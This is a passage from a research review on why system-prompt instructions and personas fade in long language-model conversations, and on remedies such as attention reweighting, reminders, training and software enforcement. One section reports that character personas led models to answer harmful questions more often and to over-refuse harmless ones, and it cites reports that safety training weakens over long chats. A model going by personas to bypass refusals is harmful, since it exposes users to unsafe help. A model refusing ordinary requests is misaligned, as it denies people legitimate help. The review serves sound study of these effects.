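Anyone who can change a model's internal calculations can strengthen the instruction without repeating it. Li and colleagues proposed an early method, called split-softmax. If π is the total attention weight on the system prompt, the method raises it to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, by changing each token's weight a_j to

a′_j = a_j · π^k / π for tokens in the system prompt

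a′_j = a_j · (1 − π^k) / (1 − π) for all other tokens

The new weights still add up to 1. Setting k to 1 leaves the original weights unchanged, while setting it to 0.5 raises the system prompt's share from 1% to 10%.

An experiment compared split-softmax with two other methods in 16-turn conversations with LLaMA2-chat-70B. One of these repeated the system prompt before the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, ran the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerated the difference between the two predictions. Stronger settings of all three methods improved compliance but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

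For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax kept the model to its instructions at least as well overall as the other methods, but repeating the prompt worked better in later turns. Guidance worked very well in the first round but much less well afterward. This would make sense if the prompt gradually lost its effect on the predictions, leaving less of a difference for guidance to amplify. The test used only five system prompts, and the model is now several generations old.

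Xiang instead adds a bonus to the attention score of each prompt token:

bonus = s · ln((q + 1) / P)

The bonus multiplies the prompt's weight relative to other text by ((q + 1) / P)^s, where q is the current position in the text, P is the length of the prompt, and s sets the bonus's strength. With s at 1, the bonus would cancel dilution in a head that otherwise gave every token the same weight.

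A chat model with 0.5 billion parameters was told to answer only in French, in single replies of 2,048 tokens. With s at 0.5, the method raised the share of replies written entirely in French from 31% to 94%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 84% without the bonus and between 94% and 100% with it.

The results were less clear in eight-turn conversations with a user who wrote in English. Without a bonus, the larger model stayed in French from start to finish in 78% of the conversations. This rose to 91% with a bonus that grew with the text, at the higher of two strengths, and to 88% with a constant bonus of the same average strength. If growing dilution were the main problem, the growing bonus should do better than the constant one. But each condition had only 32 conversations, so the difference between 91% and 88% is a single conversation.

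Extra attention can also make a model talk about its instruction. Among the larger model's long single replies, the share that discussed the instruction in the second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this was filler, because the test made the model keep writing after its story had ended. In the eight-turn conversations, where replies could end naturally, the extra talk about the instruction came mostly in the first reply.

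Changing a model's activations doesn't always change how it speaks. After a coding session, Ding and colleagues pushed the activations of Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end of the Assistant Axis. The activations moved as intended, but the answers became slightly less assistant-like, by 0.24 points. The experimenters changed only one layer, so a different intervention might still work.

### Training, and drift that levels off

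Training could reduce the need for reminders, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* describes two examples. In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (2026), Robinette and colleagues separated a model's attention to instructions from its attention to the rest of the text. They also tested prompting methods, such as repeating the instruction and summarising the conversation, and report improvements in compliance of up to 79%. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Abdulhai and colleagues made models more consistent by rewarding them for staying in character.

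Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights but not its attention mechanism. If it can still make a character much more stable, as in the second result, then dilution can't make all of the decay inevitable.

Drift may also level off without any treatment. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) argues that drift approaches a stable level, and reports that reminders of the goal at fixed turns reduced it. The simulated students, however, were still losing their symptoms at turn 28. That study compared each student with the start of the same conversation, while *Drift No More?* compared the model's output probabilities with those of a reference that stayed on its goal. In a practical task, the user may also keep mentioning the goal, whereas the friend never restated the student's persona.

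If compliance levels off, a single reminder would have only a temporary effect. In the toy calculation of self-conditioning, the compliance rate settled at 50% because the model was as likely to resume the style as to drop it. Even if a reminder restored the style in every conversation, the rate would fall back to 50%. To keep it higher, the developer would have to repeat the reminder or find a way to make the model drop the style less often or resume it more often.

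### Cost and duration

| Remedy | Cost | Side effects | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the style | An extra exchange at every turn | Interrupts the conversation | Tested only with restating at every turn |
| Repeating the persona | The full description each time | None measured | Mostly gone within four turns |
| Targeted correction | A second model and regular ratings | May improve only what the ratings cover | Tested only with repeated corrections |
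| Anchor | About 78 tokens, once | Makes answers unusually guarded | About 100 messages for personal questions |
| Extra attention | Access to the model's calculations | Can lower general performance or cause talk about the instruction | Lasts while switched on; tested for up to 16 turns |
| Training | Computing power and access to the weights | Depends on what the reward measures | Becomes part of the model |

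The anchor probably outlasted the persona reminders partly because it stayed in the conversation, while the experimenters removed each persona reminder after one reply. Repeating the anchor every 30 messages made little difference. But staying in the conversation isn't enough, since Ding and colleagues inserted a restatement of the session's original goal that also stayed there, and its effect still faded. The anchor's effect on format rules had also mostly disappeared after 100 messages.

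The anchor's long effect on personal questions may not carry over to instructed styles. The anchor prompted models to behave like assistants, which their training already favours, whereas a reminder to sound sad or talk like a sea captain works against their default voice. The closest evidence is from *SEQUOR*, where compliance recovered after a new instruction but then faded again. To test this directly, researchers could wait until a model loses its sad voice, remind it once, leave the reminder in the conversation, and count the replies until the sadness disappears again.

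## Do other system-prompt rules fade in the same way?

Rules about format and content also fade in long conversations. How fast a rule fades probably depends less on whether it concerns style than on what the model would do without it. A rule can lose its influence with little effect if the model would comply anyway, but when a rule goes against the model's usual behavior, the model complies only because of the prompt.

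### Why style might fade first

A style instruction can appear to fade much faster than another rule that has weakened equally, because the style applies to every sentence. A rule to end each reply with a reference number, for example, applies only once per reply. Suppose a model follows both instructions 99% of the time they apply, and later only 97%. Compliance with the reference number rule falls from 99% to 97% of replies. If each reply has ten sentences and one lapse is enough to fail it, compliance with the style falls from 90% to 74%, assuming that lapses are independent. In practice the difference is smaller, because judges of style usually forgive an odd sentence.

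Style can also weaken by degrees, whereas a required reference number is either present or missing. A sensitive scale may therefore detect that a voice has become slightly less sad before any other rule has visibly failed. Most styles also compete with the default voice the model learned in training.

The opposing argument is that a model receives every instruction as text. If dilution weakens an instruction to sound sad, it should also weaken a word limit in the same place. A model that copies its own lapses can omit a reference number again as easily as it can repeat a cheerful tone. On this view, the kind of rule should matter little once a test accounts for how often each rule applies and how well the model follows it at the start.

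### Numbers, formats and personas

Zhu and Yuan compared five kinds of rule in StateTrack-Bench, their test of seven models at turns 3 to 12. The rules covered numbers, formats, personas, facts to remember, and logical conditions such as a price limit on recommendations. The averages in the paper's text don't match those in its breakdown by model.

| Kind of rule | Pass rate in the text | Pass rate in the breakdown |
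|---|---|---|
| Facts | 93.7% | 95.4% |
| Numbers | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| Format | 91.4% | 85.5% |
| Persona | 89.7% | 95.2% |
| Logic | 88.6% | 83.5% |

The disagreement matters most for personas, which do slightly worse than formats in one column and much better in the other. The first column is probably correct. With 175 tests of each kind, it implies 11, 15, 15, 18 and 20 failures, which add up to the 79 that Zhu and Yuan report, while the second column implies about 92.

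The test gives no good reason to think that personas fade faster or slower than other rules. Zhu and Yuan argue that rules about numbers, formats and logic are the most fragile because they need an exact result, whereas a model can keep up a persona in many different words. In the first column, however, personas failed 18 times and formats 15. Differences this small could easily be chance, and more than half of all the failures came from one model.

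A longer test excluded that model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and covered only rules about numbers, formats and logic. The other six models followed these rules in 94.4% of cases at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. Five of the seven failures at turn 50 were counting errors, so the models failed only two of the 48 format and logic tests.

Persona failures often had a different trigger. In 71% of the failures Zhu and Yuan sampled, the model dropped the persona after an emotional message from the user. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote as a formal Victorian correspondent for eight turns, then answered such a message with "That's a great point!" It lost the formal tone and began using contractions in the same reply. This looks like a reversion to the model's default voice, because the new voice sounds much like an ordinary friendly assistant.

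### A comment in every function

Programmers often give coding agents a file of standing instructions to read at the start of each session. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested one such instruction in 1,650 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code. The agent had to begin every function (a named block of code) it wrote or changed with "// @tracked", a comment that has no effect on how the program runs.

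This rule has nothing to do with tone, and a program can check exactly whether a model followed it. Without the instruction, the models added the comment to none of 1,669 functions. With a standard instruction file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added it to 67.7% of functions.

McMillan found no detectable effect from the length of the file (25 to 500 lines), the rule's position in it, splitting the instructions across several files, or adding a second file that contradicted the rule. There is good evidence that length and contradiction had no effect, but the experiment could have missed differences of up to about six percentage points for position and the number of files.

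The odds that the agent would include the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function it wrote. Odds are the chance of complying divided by the chance of not complying, so at this rate 80% compliance would fall to about 69% after ten more functions.

The average combines tasks with very different results. Compliance showed no steady decline when the agent built a login system, but the odds of compliance fell by 17% with each function when it built a page of charts and statistics. Within that second task, the decline also depended on the type of file. In files for reusable parts of the page, compliance was 98% for the first three functions, 66% for the fourth to fifteenth, and 14% for the sixteenth to twenty-third. In files for whole pages and layouts, compliance stayed high throughout. The amount of preceding text alone can't explain that difference.

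McMillan had not planned to test for the decline and noticed it only during the analysis, so it needs an independent check. The trend was in the same direction with Claude Opus 4.6 and in a second, larger program. The user made only one request per session, so a rule can fade within a single long job as well as over many turns of conversation. The rule resembles a speaking style in that the agent had to apply it repeatedly.

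### Requests made late in a conversation

A model can also fail to follow an instruction it has just received. At the end of a long coding session, Ding and colleagues asked models for a single computer command with no introduction or formatting. The instruction was in the latest message, so its age could not have caused any failure.

Ding and colleagues gave this request to 12 models, and four Anthropic models accounted for most of the format failures. They link this to the session, in which Claude had written the assistant's side and the Anthropic models took on the same manner. Models from other companies mostly kept to the format, but several wrote much longer replies than they did after meaningless filler, in the strongest cases more than ten times as long. Newer models often followed strict format rules almost perfectly.

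A long session can improve the content of a reply while making its format worse. When three models continued a programming task, they filled in the details of the next step more accurately after a real session on that task than after an unrelated session of equal length. The related session contained file names and error messages that they needed.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tested how well models followed new instructions after long dialogues. Some instructions were general requests, such as converting a number to binary, and others set a precise condition, such as using at least four different conjunctions. Models playing a character generally did worse on both kinds than the same models without one. As interviews with the character went on, the models' answers to general requests improved towards the level of those without one. In long practical dialogues, the answers improved at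 first and then got worse, and they also got worse in models without a character.

Some of what looks like decay may be a general difficulty following instructions, even new ones, after a lot of text. An experimenter can check by giving some models the rule at the start of a conversation and others the same rule late in the conversation. In *SEQUOR*, models followed a new constraint about as well late in a conversation as at the beginning, which suggests the general difficulty was small there.

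### How many rules can a model follow?

A system prompt may contain dozens of rules, and having so many can cause a model to miss some of them even at the start of a conversation. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) measured this with very simple rules. GPT-4o mini had to rewrite a text of unconnected words using a list of replacements, such as one common word for another. A program checked 642,430 replacements.

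Kutomanov defines a model's instruction capacity as the number of rules, m, at which it still makes a given share of the replacements correctly:

π(m; x⁰) = q

Here π is the probability of a correct replacement, q is the required share, and x⁰ means that everything else about the task, such as the text's length, is as easy as possible. With q at 95%, GPT-4o mini's capacity was about 37 or 38 rules.

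That figure applies to each replacement separately. If 37 rules each applied once and errors were independent, only about 15% of answers would be entirely correct. Capacity also depends on how often the rules apply. With eight rules that covered every word in a text, the model got about half the replacements right. With eight rules and a text of 64 different words, it got nearly all of them right, even though the text was longer. With rules for every word, the capacity was only 18 or 19.

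A style instruction is more like a rule that covers every word than one that applies occasionally. But replacing words in a meaningless text is very different from speaking sadly. Each of these tests was also a single request, so they show how rules compete for a model's capacity but not how a rule fades over time.

Kutomanov also describes two related experiments from 2026. Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules. By 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one, regardless of where the rules were placed or how they were laid out. Mittal had models follow format rules while doing other tasks, including arithmetic problems and retelling a long text. Compliance with the format rules fell by 2% to 21%, and by up to half for rules about the end of the answer. Format rules could also hurt performance on the tasks. One model's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 93% to 27% when it had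 to follow a format rule.

Mittal's test resembles the one in which London students had to sound like newsreaders while doing sums or retelling a story. It supports the prediction that competing demands weaken an instruction, but it doesn't show whether they weaken it more or less than a long conversation does.

### Rules that outlast their withdrawal

A model may also keep following a rule after the user withdraws it. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B in 240 scripted conversations of four to eight turns. The user added, changed and withdrew rules such as writing in capitals, avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase, and programs checked every reply.

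Compliance with the current rules fell from 89% at the first turn to 65% at the eighth. Some of this drop may have come from having more rules to follow, because conversations began with one or two and later had up to three. The model also still followed withdrawn rules about 11% of the time. That figure includes only rules that the model would satisfy by chance in fewer than 5% of replies, so chance can explain less than half of these cases.

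Copying could explain why the same model dropped rules it should have followed and kept following rules it should have dropped. Once a model has written several replies without commas, those replies remain in the conversation as examples, even after the user lifts the ban. Simple dilution explains the persistence of a withdrawn rule less easily, as was also the case in Zhu's tests of withdrawn coding requirements. Varshney and Yadav didn't test copying directly, for example by adding commas to the earlier replies.

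Reminding the model of its rules at every turn helped only if the reminder left out rules that had been withdrawn. The table shows the results from a second set of 300 conversations.

| What the model received before each reply | Followed current rules | Followed withdrawn rules |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 80% | 13% |
| A list of current rules | 88% | 15% |
| The same list, plus withdrawn rules marked "do not follow" | 87% | 38% |

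Naming a withdrawn rule made the model much more likely to follow it, even under a heading that told it not to.

Training produced a reverse form of the recall-compliance gap, in which the model could state that a rule no longer applied and still obey it. Varshney and Yadav trained the model to write out the current and withdrawn rules before each reply. It then listed them correctly at 92% of turns, but it followed withdrawn rules in 26% of cases, up from 11%. A further round of training taught the model to prefer replies that ignored withdrawn rules, which reduced the rate to 4%. The trained model's score on a general test of instruction following fell to 66.0%, from 72.5% before training.

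Larger models have less trouble dropping an old rule. When Zhu and Yuan withdrew or changed a rule, their seven models followed the old version in only 1 of 35 cases. None of these tests covered a tone of voice or a persona, so it remains unclear whether a model told to stop talking like a sea captain would fully stop.

### What the model would do anyway

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that rules forbidding something tended to fade as conversations grew longer, while rules requiring something tended to last. But the required comment in McMillan's coding sessions faded, and compliance with prohibitions barely fell in Mittal's experiment.

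A better guide may be how often the model would satisfy the rule if nobody had stated it. Let b be that rate, and let w be the share of replies in which the instruction has its full effect. In the remaining replies, the model does what it would have done anyway. The compliance rate is then

C = w + (1 − w) · b

If w falls from w₁ to w₂, the compliance rate falls by (w₁ − w₂)(1 − b). The closer b is to 1, the smaller the loss. In the next table, the values of b come from McMillan's study and from Varshney and Yadav's. The values of w are invented and fall from 0.9 to 0.5 for every rule.

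| Rule | Satisfied without being told (b) | Compliance, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| Put a set comment in every function | 0% | 90% → 50% |
| Use no commas | At most 5% | 90% → 52% |
| Avoid one particular word | About 94% | 99% → 97% |

The ban on commas would seem to break down while the ban on a word would hardly change, even though both are prohibitions, because nearly all replies contain commas and most wouldn't contain a particular word anyway. The formula is only a sketch, since it assumes that every instruction weakens at the same rate and that the model's habits don't change during the conversation.

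This also fits the speech experiments, in which happy voices lasted and sad ones faded.

### When losing a persona makes a model more cautious

If a persona makes a model depart from its trained behaviour, losing the persona can restore behaviour that the developer wants. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested this with harmful questions and with harmless ones that sounded alarming, such as how to "kill" a computer program. At the start of a dialogue, models playing fictional characters answered harmful questions more often than they did without a character. As the characters faded, refusals of harmful questions rose towards the models' usual rate, in both interviews and practical dialogues.

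The instruction that faded here was the character description. The refusals came from training rather than the prompt, so they returned as the prompt's influence weakened. A developer who saw only the rising refusals might wrongly conclude that the model was getting better at following its rules.

Refusals of harmless questions didn't follow the same pattern. Models playing characters refused these questions more often than usual at the start, and the rate rose further in interviews instead of returning to normal, so reversion alone can't explain the increase. For example, after a long interview, a model playing the teenager Juno MacGuff refused to give Minnie Mouse's home address, while the same model without a character explained that Minnie lives in the world of Disney cartoons. Some of these refusals may have been in character, but others sounded like an ordinary assistant being too careful.

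Training reinforces only some of the safety rules in a system prompt. Models will usually refuse to help with violence whatever the prompt contains. But a bank might tell its chatbot never to recommend particular shares, which an ordinary assistant might be willing to discuss. That rule asks for more caution than the model was trained to show, so it could fade like an instructed style.

### What OpenAI reports about long conversations

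Even behaviour that comes from training can weaken. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post about users in distress, OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows, according to the news report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. OpenAI gave the example that ChatGPT might correctly direct a person to a helpline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that went against its safeguards.

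This limits what we can conclude from the fictional characters. In the formula above, b would fall as the conversation went on, so a rule that agreed with the model's training would lose some of its support. The default assistant manner also changed in the long coding sessions. Training therefore gives a rule a second source of support, but that support can weaken too.

OpenAI has since reported progress in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which describes training ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation when it answers a later message. In the company's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. The post doesn't give starting rates, so these figures can't be converted into failure rates. The tests were also deliberately difficult,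 so they don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) deals with instructions more directly. It reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions when they worked for a long time without supervision. Training a model to remember instructions kept its behaviour in line with what users wanted for longer. OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't separate forgetting an instruction from remembering it without following it. Still, the post is evidence that the weakness extends beyond style and that training can reduce it.

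### What a developer can infer

A developer can estimate which rules are at risk by removing each one from the system prompt and counting how often the model still complies. The more compliance drops, the more likely the rule is to cause trouble when its influence weakens. Rules with a large drop need testing in conversations as long as the real ones. The test conversations should include the same kinds of task, because in McMillan's study the task affected compliance more than anything about the instruction file did.

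If ordinary software can enforce a rule, it is usually better to put the rule there than in the prompt. McMillan notes that nothing in an instruction file confirms that the agent has followed it, so a programmer may not notice a missed rule without an automatic check. In one of Zhu and Yuan's conversations, the user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend anything over $50, and eight turns later it suggested headphones costing $349. A shop could prevent this by removing products over $50 from the list that the model can search, so that the limit would not depend on the model following an instruction.

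| Rule | How software could enforce it |
|---|---|
| Put a set comment in every function | Add the comment automatically |
| Give the answer in a fixed data format | Reject any reply that a program can't read |
| Keep replies under 80 words | Count the words and ask for a shorter version |
| Recommend nothing over $50 | Remove dearer products before the model sees them |
| Never refund more than $100 | Set the limit in the payment system |
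| Reply in French | Detect the language and ask again if it is wrong |

Some of these methods give more protection than others. A payment system can block a large refund, while a word counter can only detect a long reply and trigger another attempt. Zhu and Yuan tested a method of the second kind. It restated the rule at every turn in a form a program could check, then allowed up to two more attempts if the reply failed. At turn 12, the pass rate rose from 88% to 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 54% to 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 62% of the average improvement came from restating the rule and 24% from the checks and new attempts. The method used 18% to 47% more tokens, and replies took up to twice as long.

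Any system that restates rules needs an accurate record of which ones still apply. When Zhu and Yuan deliberately gave models an outdated list, the models followed the old rule in 26 of 35 cases, compared with 1 of 35 when they had only the conversation. After the list was corrected, no model followed the old rule. Varshney and Yadav's results suggest that deleting a withdrawn rule from the list works better than marking it as withdrawn, at least for small models.

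Moving rules into software also shortens the prompt, so the model has fewer instructions to follow at once. Most of the remaining rules will be ones a simple program can't check, such as sounding sympathetic, explaining things plainly or talking like a sea captain. For these, a developer can use reminders and have people or another model review replies from late in real conversations.
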